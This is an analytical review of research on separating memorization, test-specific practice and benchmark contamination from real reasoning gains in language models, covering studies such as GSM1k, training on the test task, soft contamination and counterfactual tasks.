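The network keeps the features with the highest utility. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%. In both tasks, the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of only 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only features of the common task, and one with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

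A small model changes when it trains on a rare example, but training on common text overwrites the change before the next example arrives. To test this, the researchers varied the spacing of the examples while keeping their total number the same. Models given 100 examples together every 100 batches learned the comparison task less well than models given one example in every batch. They also measured how closely the updates from ordinary text lined up with the direction of change that the task required, on a scale where 0 means no overlap. The overlap varied widely in a 20-million-parameter model, averaging 0.10, and averaged practically zero in a 1-billion-parameter model.

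The larger models learned the general rule partly because they retained examples long enough to build on them. This makes it harder to treat recall and reasoning as competing explanations when comparing models of different sizes. Evidence that a larger model remembers more does not show that its higher score comes from memory alone.

More data can make up for a small model's size, but only up to a point. Huang and colleagues use a standard formula for loss, with N for parameters, D for training tokens and the other letters for constants:

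loss = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

Adding data shrinks the last term but leaves A / N^α unchanged, so a small enough model can never match a much larger one. But the formula describes average loss over all the training text, so it doesn't show whether factual knowledge and reasoning skills need different mixes of parameters and data. Huang and colleagues also point out that adding more examples of a task may be cheaper than building a larger model. A small new model could catch up with a large old one this way.

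Their largest model had 4 billion parameters and both tasks were artificial, so they offer this as one cause among several. In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) studied larger models on real benchmarks in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 59.4% with 8 billion parameters and 65.8% with 32 billion. OpenAI's GPT-OSS averaged 59.5% with 20 billion and 66.9% with 120 billion.

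Lin and Huang ran each model ten times and kept the questions on which the larger model's success rate was at least 60 percentage points higher, which left 115 for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare the two models' chains of thought and list the larger one's advantages, then grouped these advantages by meaning. Many groups concerned what they call "constraint-guided reasoning". The larger model worked out which conditions an answer must satisfy and used them to rule out possibilities, while the smaller one relied more on trial and error.

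The description is plausible, but the method was likely to produce a flattering one. Lin and Huang told Gemini which model was right, asked it to explain that model's success, and left out questions on which the smaller model did better. A fairer test would hide the results from Gemini and include those questions. It would also check how familiar the problems were, because a model that remembers the standard trick for a type of problem will look more systematic than one that has to search for it.

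### Newer models with the same training computation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made the most careful comparison by age. They tested 56 base models (models without separate post-training) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They included only models with a known number of training tokens, so that they could estimate training computation with the formula above. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as adding instructions and exam-style questions to the pre-training text.

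They used MMLU and GSM8K, the exam questions and grade-school word problems from the previous section, and fitted this equation to the scores:

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new + r

C is training computation and r is the score from guessing. Scores start to rise when log C reaches c, and α is the slope after that. "New" is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one. θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same training computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

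Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the newer models had been given more practice for this kind of test. Without further evidence, the effect of that practice would look like considerable progress in how models learn. They call it "training on the test task", and it does not require any of the actual test questions. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, so they gave every model the same practice instead of trying to detect which models had already had some.

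Fine-tuning for MMLU used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and fine-tuning for GSM8K used about 600,000 mathematics examples. Every model went through each set three times. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little.

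The researchers then tried to reproduce the newer models' lead using only older models. They copied the older models and gave the copies one round of practice. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When both groups received the full practice, the gap shrank to about half a point again.

On three tests, the newer models' lead depended on the format of the questions. In a "cloze" test, the evaluator gives the model a question without listing the options, then takes as its answer the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead on two tests that normally use this format, HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with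 all four options listed, the newer models led by 11 and 12 points. Changing MMLU from multiple choice to cloze cut their lead from 7 points to under 1.

Leaked questions can't easily explain this pattern, because a newer model that had memorized the answers to ARC Challenge should have done better in both formats. The newer models seem to have been mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, without knowing much more of the material. The format results aren't evidence about GSM8K, because its questions have no options to list.

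### What remained after equal practice

With equal practice, the newer models kept a small part of their lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also plotted the best score that any model had reached at each level of training computation. Models from after November 2023 had raised these best scores, but equal practice reduced the improvement to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

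The average lead is also less certain on GSM8K, the test that depends more on reasoning. In an appendix, the researchers estimate the effect of a model's age separately from that of practice. The estimates are close to zero, with standard errors of 0.9 points for MMLU and 3.2 for GSM8K. By the usual rule of two standard errors, the newer models could still have a real lead of about 6 points on GSM8K, but no more than about 1.5 on MMLU.

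Practice also changed how individual models compared. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed about the same trend. On GSM8K, the average model moved 7.7 places in a ranking of 56 models, and one moved 21 places.

Practice also made the gains on MMLU less sudden. Before practice, the older models' scores began to rise at about 10²² training operations, roughly what the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters received. After practice on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly what the 410-million-parameter Pythia received. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of computation explained 63% of the variation before practice and 95% after it. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover this case, because the jump on MMLU remained when the researchers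 used the Brier score. The jump fits better with the Qwen experiment in the previous section, where the models first had to learn to reply with one of the options.

### What equal practice can hide

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model already had or teach it a new one, and the final scores look the same either way. This is a minor problem for MMLU, where the practice mostly taught a format. It is more serious for GSM8K, because a model that trains on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may well get better at mathematics. Similarly, two students may get equal marks after a course even if one had taken it before and started out better at the subject. The GSM8K result suggests that practice could supply most of the newer models' advantage, but it doesn't show that their original 19-point lead reflected no real difference in ability.

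Equal practice on one kind of problem also does little to show how models compare on other kinds. Two models could tie on grade-school word problems after the same preparation and still differ on questions unlike those they practiced. Better reasoning should show up on those questions, so an evaluator who uses this method should also test both fine-tuned models on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

Fine-tuning with the usual settings lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, the Qwen 2 models and two OLMo models, all of which belong to the newer group. The researchers therefore used a lower learning rate for these models, which changes the parameters less at each step. As a check, they searched for the learning rate that gave each newer model its highest MMLU score and left the older models with their original settings. The estimated difference moved only from half a point in favour of the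 older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones. They report this check only for MMLU.

The method also works only if fine-tuning brings every model to the point where more practice stops helping. Otherwise, any newer models that had already practised for the test would still have an advantage after equal fine-tuning. The newer models' small gains suggest that they were near that point, but models might never reach it on a test with little suitable practice material.

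The newest of the 56 models dates from June 2024, before companies began to sell reasoning models that produce long chains of thought. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results for 36 instruction and chat models and on five harder benchmarks, so the effect isn't limited to base models or to two old tests. Their result is a good reason to suspect that practice also affects newer comparisons, but it can't show how much of a 2026 model's lead comes from practice.

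### Applying the method to closed models

An evaluator outside the company can't do this comparison properly on a closed model. The regression requires the number of parameters and training tokens, which the company usually keeps secret. The remedy requires further training, so the evaluator needs either the parameters themselves or a fine-tuning service from the company. With a service, the evaluator may not be able to choose the learning rate or confirm that practice has stopped helping. Fine-tuning also takes much more computing time than testing. It took about 10,000 hours on H100 graphics processors for the 56 models, compared with about 400 hours to test them.

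A closed model has usually also had extensive post-training, possibly including reinforcement learning on problems like those in the test. An evaluator can't undo that practice, and further fine-tuning might damage abilities that depend on it.

A weaker substitute for fine-tuning is to put the same solved examples in both models' prompts, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this much weaker practice. Another is to ask the same questions in several formats, which takes little effort and is probably more useful. If the newer model leads by 12 points when it chooses from four options but by 1 point when it writes the answer itself, much of its lead depends on the format. A lead that stays the same in every format could still come from practice with the subject.

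### What developers say about recent gains

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures they had previously kept secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that this includes post-training. A reply in the thread notes that "most" could leave out the company's strongest models. The limit is still about 120 times the estimate for Llama 2 70B, so training computation has also grown.

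"Algorithmic progress" usually means getting a better result from the same amount of computation. The 7- and 19-point leads would count as progress by that definition, but nearly all of both disappeared when the older models had the same practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who measured the leads, suggest that training on the test task may even be the main way developers have made models more efficient, though that may be less true of later models. A claim of algorithmic progress could therefore reflect better reasoning, better recall or more practice.

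Pre-training loss, where lower is better, is useful here because drilling a model on multiple-choice questions should do little to improve it. OpenAI measured this loss for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability that the models assigned to a typical correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

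Researchers disagree about the cause of the steep fall. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. On that account, the fall is partly catching up and need not continue.

Lower loss on code doesn't show whether the model remembers more programming libraries and common patterns or is better at working out what a function has to do next. The code was not in the training data, so the model can't have memorized the file itself, but most new code contains many familiar pieces.

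Loss also leaves out post-training, as Kaplan points out, so it is useful for finding pairs of models whose pre-training was about equally good. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index that combines results from many benchmarks. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, adds GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

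GPT-4o and o3 are probably the closest that outsiders have to a matched pair of models from a leading company. Comparing them suggests that most of the 22 points came from what happened after pre-training. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning, but o3 also thinks for longer before it answers. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at combining steps, or give it a lot of practice on the types of problem in benchmarks.

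The timing of the gains gives some further support to reinforcement learning as a cause. Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a similar index, found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. A later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous author's running forum thread, points out that OpenAI's models account for that change and that Anthropic's began improving faster only in late 2025. The author suspects that each company's progress sped up once, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. This is a reasonable guess at most, because it rests on two companies and a handful of models.

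METR's time horizons are closer to practical work. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

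Completing a day's work is better evidence of useful ability than an exam score, because a model can't do it by recalling one answer. But a long software task may consist largely of familiar steps, such as setting up a database or fixing a common error, and a model that remembers how to do each one reliably will get further. A model that is 99% reliable on each step would complete 69 independent steps without an error about half the time. At 99.5%, it would complete 138 steps about half the time. Halving the error rate doubles the time horizon in this example, whether the model makes fewer errors because it reasons better or because it has seen more of the steps before.

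## Checking whether the test was seen in training

Even when two models match in size and practice, the newer one has had more chance to see the test questions in training, because its data runs to a later date. It may have seen them on the benchmark's web page, in copies of that page, or in articles that quote a question and explain the answer.

A simple formula gives the size of the bias. Let s be the share of questions that a model can solve without having seen them, and c the share whose answers it remembers. If the remembered questions are no easier than the rest, then

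score = s + c × (1 − s)

If both models can solve half of the questions and the newer one also remembers 10% of the answers, the newer one scores 55% and the older one scores 50%. If both can solve 95%, the same leak adds only half a point. So a leak distorts scores most on hard tests, and a strong model may show no sign of a leak on an easy test even if it remembers many of the answers.

There are several ways to look for leaks, and each has gaps:

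| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for matching text | Copied questions | Reworded questions, and anything in data that the developer keeps secret |
| Compare questions from before and after the cutoff | Higher scores on older questions | Leaks that don't raise scores on the older questions |
| Write a fresh twin of the test | Memory of particular questions | Practice at that kind of question |
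| Ask the model to complete or reconstruct a question | Questions that the model can repeat | Questions that it learned from but can't repeat |

### Searching for copied questions

Companies rarely publish their training data, but many models learn partly from the same public collections of web text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, made 46 terabytes of this text searchable with a compressed index of a kind that biologists use for genomes. They then looked for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and called it "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appeared somewhere in a collection. These are the shares of dirty questions for five of the benchmarks:

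| Benchmark | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM (up to 2022) | One web crawl from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| MBPP, basic Python exercises | 0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The AIME row shows the cutoff bias. Text from 2022 can't contain a contest from 2024, but a model trained on the 2025 crawl could have seen three of the contest's 30 problems. Newer text doesn't always contain more of a benchmark. MMLU is more common in DCLM than in the 2025 crawl, probably because DCLM selects from many years of crawls rather than one. Most of the dirty questions in DCLM (83%) appeared together with the answer in the benchmark's format.

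A search like this finds test questions that a developer could have used in training but may have removed, since developers usually try to filter them out. It also misses reworded questions. Xu and colleagues searched only for exact matches, so the near-zero figures for MBPP don't prove that its problems are absent.

### Searching for reworded questions

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test items. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They counted a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, so a more general problem with the same solution also counted.

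The researchers started with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They applied it to all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test problem and each of five training datasets, they took the most similar 0.1% of items and had Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 of them. Gemini 3 Pro then checked the pairs Flash had accepted.

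Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems the researchers used from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The researchers also ran the filters that developers had described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, along with some standard alternatives. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all of them together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Most such filters look for shared strings of text, and a reworded problem has few strings in common with the original.

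The shares of affected problems are sensitive to mistakes by the judges, because a single false match counts a problem as affected. In a hand-checked sample of 190 pairs, Flash wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. If errors were independent, even a 1% error rate would give 63% of problems at least one false match among 100 candidates. The second judge must have caught some of these errors, and Flash also missed many real duplicates, so the CodeForces figure could be too high or too low. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. But MBPP includes tasks like flattening a nested list, which any large collection of code will contain, so a figure near 100% is unsurprising.

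### How much reworded questions help

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on new duplicates of one half, with chains of thought written by Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control, the model has learned something that helps only with that benchmark, which they call shallow generalization.

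| Benchmark | Before | Half with duplicates in training | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | TrueDetective: 28.3% to 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | ARC Challenge: 50.1% to 49.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3% to 67.0% |

MuSR scores rose by up to 22 points, and the gain was just as large on questions without duplicates in the training set, which memorizing particular answers can't explain. On MBPP, exact copies had a different effect from reworded ones, raising scores by 17 points on the half of the test that was copied and only 2 on the other half, as memorization would.

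The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves. Olmo 3 scores close to random guessing on TrueDetective, so the test may be too hard for it to show any improvement. ARC Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, is the closest match to its benchmark, and the score on it rose by 12 points. The practice therefore carried over in the one case with a suitable control. The researchers acknowledge these weaknesses and recommend controls on which the model already scores well above chance.

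They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training items most similar to MuSR. This barely changed the score, and they conclude that similarity of topic isn't enough to change it much. But Olmo 3's data contained nothing much like MuSR, so even the most similar items were not very similar.

A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. For MBPP, 40% of the 0.1% of training items closest to each test problem were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training items. The researchers applied this rate to MuSR by taking 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replacing 500 of them with four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 scored 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points higher on the other half of MuSR than copies trained on clean data. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 came from the clean copy getting worse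 in the later passes.

"Realistic" is fair for a benchmark of common exercises like MBPP, but for MuSR the natural rate of duplicates in Olmo 3's data was apparently zero. In fine-tuning, the duplicates also made up 5% of the data and were the last thing the models trained on, whereas in pre-training they would be scattered among trillions of tokens.

The gain on the unseen half matters most for comparing two models. It resembles the effect of practice in the previous section, where fine-tuning all models on the same task removed most of the newer models' lead. An evaluator will not detect this gain by replacing a leaked test with new questions of the same kind, because the model is better at those too.

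### Comparing questions from before and after the cutoff

If a model does better on questions written before its training cutoff than on later ones, it may have seen the earlier ones in training. This check needs only dated questions, so it also works on closed models. When comparing two models, the evaluator can look at questions written between their cutoffs, which only the newer model could have seen. Suppose the newer model leads by 10 points on questions from before both cutoffs, 18 on those from between them, and 10 on those from after both. The extra 8 points in the middle group probably come from contamination, since a change in difficulty over time would affect both models. The lead on questions from after both cutoffs is the one to report.

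Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that the result depends heavily on how the questions are written. They had OpenAI's o4-mini turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions that each took more than five steps to solve. The papers covered 26 months, and all eight tested models had training cutoffs within that period. On average, the models scored 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, possibly because the later papers were easier.

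The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of the same kind of paper. On one set, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on abstracts from after their cutoffs. On another, three newer models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems from after their cutoffs. That drop was no longer clear when o4-mini reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

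To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers from the published training data of OLMo 2 and wrote both fill-in-the-blank and multi-step questions about each. They ranked 10,000 training documents by their effect on the model's answers, using an influence formula like the one Ruis and colleagues used. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the multi-step ones. OLMo 2 had trained on all 40 papers, so the absence of a drop doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the material. It may still be partly reassuring, because seeing a paper in training seems to help little with multi-step questions about it.

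*InteractBench* (2026) includes a similar check on more recent models. It reports competitive programming scores for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, by the year of the problems. No model's score dropped suddenly as the problems became newer. This rules out a large leak confined to a particular period, but there would also be no sudden drop if problems from every year had leaked to a similar extent.

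### Writing a fresh twin of an old test

A twin is a new set of questions that matches an old benchmark in style and difficulty. Models that remember the old questions should do worse on the twin. The best-known example is GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K commissioned by the company Scale AI. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how human writers produced it without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a given number of steps. Other people solved the problems independently, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. The team also discarded problems so that the answers would be similar in size to those in GSM8K, since models find large numbers harder. In the end, 1,205 of 2,108 problems remained.

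The researchers made several checks on the match:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

With the difficulty matched this closely, a drop on the new problems is good evidence that something about the old ones had helped the model. The largest drops were about 8 points. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, at nearly every size, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about equally well on both tests. A small gap for a single model is weak evidence, because with about 1,200 questions in each set and scores near 80%, chance alone can produce a difference of 3 points.

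Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Microsoft's Phi-2 lost 6 points but still got over half of GSM1k right. The researchers suggest that the leading models either had cleaner training data or were good enough at arithmetic to solve the problems without memorizing them. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula at the start of this section also predicts little or no drop for the strongest models, since a leak can barely raise the score of a model that can already solve nearly everything.

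Zhang and colleagues also tested whether leaked questions explained the drops. They measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K, on the assumption that a model gives more probability to text it has seen. Models that gave the text higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One mathematics model gave it fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. The Llemma models gave it high probability and had almost no drop, although their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Some developers may have raised their GSM8K scores without a direct leak, by collecting similar problems for training or by using the GSM8K score to choose which version of a model to release.

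A twin test also becomes less reliable over time. The researchers kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, and after publication it can leak into training data like any other benchmark.

### Using people to check that old and new questions are equally hard

Hu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, used the same design with Chinese riddles called *xiehouyu*. In the riddle "Confucius moves house", the literal answer is "nothing but books", but the intended answer is "nothing but losses" because the words for "book" and "lose" sound the same. The researchers took old riddles from a dictionary and had linguistics students write new ones. They then asked more than 100 native speakers and a range of models to choose the intended answer from four options.

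The native speakers are the check on difficulty. They were about as accurate on new riddles as on old ones that they rated as unfamiliar, so a much larger gap for a model suggests memory:

| | Old, unfamiliar riddles | New riddles | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 71.5% | 68.6% | 2.9 |
| Six leading Chinese models, average | 90.6% | 67.0% | 23.6 |
| Six leading US models, average | 82.7% | 77.5% | 5.1 |
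| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.8% | 64.9% | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1% | 83.9% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4% | 92.6% | −0.2 |

An evaluator with only the old riddles would have ranked DeepSeek-V3.2 about 11 points above Claude Opus 4.6, but on the new riddles it scored 19 points below. The Chinese companies' models probably trained on much more Chinese text, including rare riddles. These models also wrote about 41% more text when answering new riddles than old ones, compared with 2% more for the US models. This is consistent with the Chinese companies' models having recognized many of the old riddles.

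Riddles that are equally hard for native speakers may not be equally hard for models. The small gaps for Claude and Gemini are further evidence that the new riddles weren't unusually hard for models in general. Hu and colleagues also point out that the gap gives only a minimum for how much a model has memorized. Gemini may have memorized every riddle in the dictionary and still have no gap, because it can work out the new ones as well. The students based most of the new riddles on pairs of similar-sounding words from existing ones, so memory could have helped a little with those too.

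### Asking the model to finish the question

If a model can complete a test question after seeing only the beginning, it has probably seen the question before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the remaining 40% exactly for 54.6% of the problems. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set from May 2025, neither model completed any problem exactly from the first 60%.

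These results are hard to explain without contamination, but the test needs a control because some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen and Llama each completed 5% of the LiveMathBench problems exactly. The comparison with a new test and a second model shows how much of the success comes from guessing.

The finding also helped explain why other researchers had seen Qwen2.5 improve on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random, which should teach it nothing about mathematics. Wu and colleagues got the same result, then repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic that the model can't have seen. This time, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had merely made the model better at retrieving answers it remembered.

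This is plausible, though long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from learning the expected answer format. Contamination wasn't Qwen's only advantage, since with correct rewards it improved more than Llama on the new arithmetic. An evaluator who saw only the MATH-500 scores could easily have mistaken the effect of the random rewards for better reasoning.

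A model's failure to complete a test question is weak evidence that it hasn't seen the question, especially after reinforcement learning, which rewards the answer and doesn't train the model to repeat the question. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier detection methods do little better than guessing when test questions leak at this stage, and proposes a method that does better. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) covers ten detection methods and finds that reinforcement learning on clean problems can hide the traces of an earlier leak.

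### Reconstructing a question from its answer choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, used a looser version of this test to ask whether larger models do better on medical exams because they remember more. They tested 14 models on 3,076 questions. For 12 of the models and 2,576 of the questions, they also showed the model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the result matched the original. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest 9.3%.

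Models averaged 88.4% accuracy on questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on those they could not. The advantage on familiar questions grew from 7.4 points to 14.5 when the models had to answer without seeing the choices. But every model could reconstruct only a minority of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was close to its overall score.

The larger model from each company beat the smaller one by 8.7 points on average across all the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked at the questions that only the larger model got right. In all six pairs, the larger model could reconstruct these questions less often than questions in general, by 6.5 points on average. One might expect the opposite if the larger models had won by remembering more questions.

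Reconstruction is a rough proxy for memory, however. A good model may be able to guess what the question was about from four diseases with similar symptoms. The reconstructions the judge accepted contained only 18.5% of the original's words on average, compared with 10.9% for those it rejected, so few can have resembled Qwen's exact completions. A model may also remember an answer without being able to reconstruct the question.

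Difficulty is a bigger problem, because easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct. That could produce the 7.4-point advantage without any memory. It could also produce the 6.5-point difference. Questions that only the larger model got right are harder than average, because the smaller model failed them, so the larger model should be able to reconstruct fewer of them whether or not memory helped. A fairer test would compare these questions with others of the same difficulty, measured for example by how many of the remaining models got them right.

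The pairs are also uneven. Llama 3.1 8B is nine months older than its larger partner, Llama 4 Maverick, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B is 11 months older than GPT-5.6 Luna, whose size is secret. In these pairs, generation and probably training cutoff change along with size. DeepSeek's smaller model almost matched its partner, but it has 284 billion parameters. That is more than the active parameters of some of the "larger" models, and more than the total parameters of one of them, MedGemma 27B. When the researchers replaced the two larger models of unknown size with open ones, the average lead fell from 8.7 points to 7.2.

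The figures allow a rough estimate of how much memory could matter. If the whole familiarity advantage of 7.4 points came from memory, it would add about 2.0 points to the score of a model that can reconstruct 26.8% of the questions, and 0.7 to the score of one that can reconstruct 9.3%. The difference of 1.3 points is small compared with the larger models' average lead of 10.1 points on these 2,576 questions. Memory could explain much more of that lead only if the models also remembered many answers to questions they couldn't reconstruct.

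## Rewriting questions to defeat memory

Writing and checking a new set of matching questions, such as GSM1k, takes a lot of work. It is easier to rewrite the old questions, keeping the reasoning each one needs and changing whatever a model could match to its training data. As with a new set, a model that had memorized the original answers should do worse on the rewritten questions.

Take a problem in which Ana buys 4 pens at $3 each, pays with a $20 note and gets $8 in change. An evaluator could change it in several ways:

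| Change | New version | Answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and story | Tom hires 4 bikes at $3 each and pays with a $20 note | $8 | The old answer is still right |
| Numbers | Ana buys 17 pens at $13 each and pays with $500 | $279 | The arithmetic is harder |
| Irrelevant fact | Two of Ana's pens are blue | $8 | The fact may make the question ambiguous |
| Rule | All the numbers are in base nine | $6 | The model may have had little practice with the rule |

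If an evaluator rewords a question but keeps its numbers, the two versions are probably equally hard, though a model that recognizes the numbers can still answer from memory. Changing the numbers prevents this but may make the arithmetic harder. Adding an irrelevant fact exposes a model that uses every detail in a problem because practice problems usually require it. Adding a new rule changes the problem most, because the usual procedure then gives a wrong answer.

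Most published studies report each model's drop from the originals to the rewritten questions. To compare two models, an evaluator also needs to know how much of the newer model's gain is left:

gain on rewritten questions = gain on originals − (newer model's drop − older model's drop)

Suppose the older model's score falls from 80% to 72% when the questions are rewritten, and the newer model's falls from 92% to 84%. Both lose 8 points, which may well mean that both rely partly on memory. But the newer model leads by 12 points on either version, so memory doesn't explain its lead. If the newer model had fallen to 76%, its lead would have shrunk to 4 points, and memory could explain the other 8.

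### Changing the rules

The base-nine sum from the first section is one of the tests in Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They took 11 tasks that language models do well and changed a condition that people usually take for granted. They call the results counterfactual tasks. In their notation, a task is a function that turns an input x into an output y under a set of conditions w:

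y = f_w(x)

An ordinary benchmark uses new inputs under the usual conditions. A counterfactual task changes w, while the general method for getting from x to y stays the same. These are some of the tasks:

| Task | Usual condition | Changed condition | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | Give the next whole number |
| Running and writing programs | Python, which numbers list positions from 0 | An invented language that numbers them from 1 | Pick an item from a list |
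| Logic | Premises that fit common sense | Premises that contradict it | Say which premise is true |
| Locating objects | East is (1, 0) | Swapped, rotated or shuffled axes | Give the coordinates for each direction |
| Guitar and ukulele chords | Standard tuning | One or two strings tuned differently | Give the first three notes on each string |
| Chess openings | Normal starting position | Knights and bishops swapped | Say where those pieces start |

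The others involve English sentences with a different word order, drawings turned upside down or rotated, tunes in a new key, and the card game SET.

The comprehension checks test whether the model has overlooked the new condition. In base nine, for example, the number after 18 is 20. If a model knows this but still gets base-nine sums wrong, it has failed at the task despite understanding the condition.

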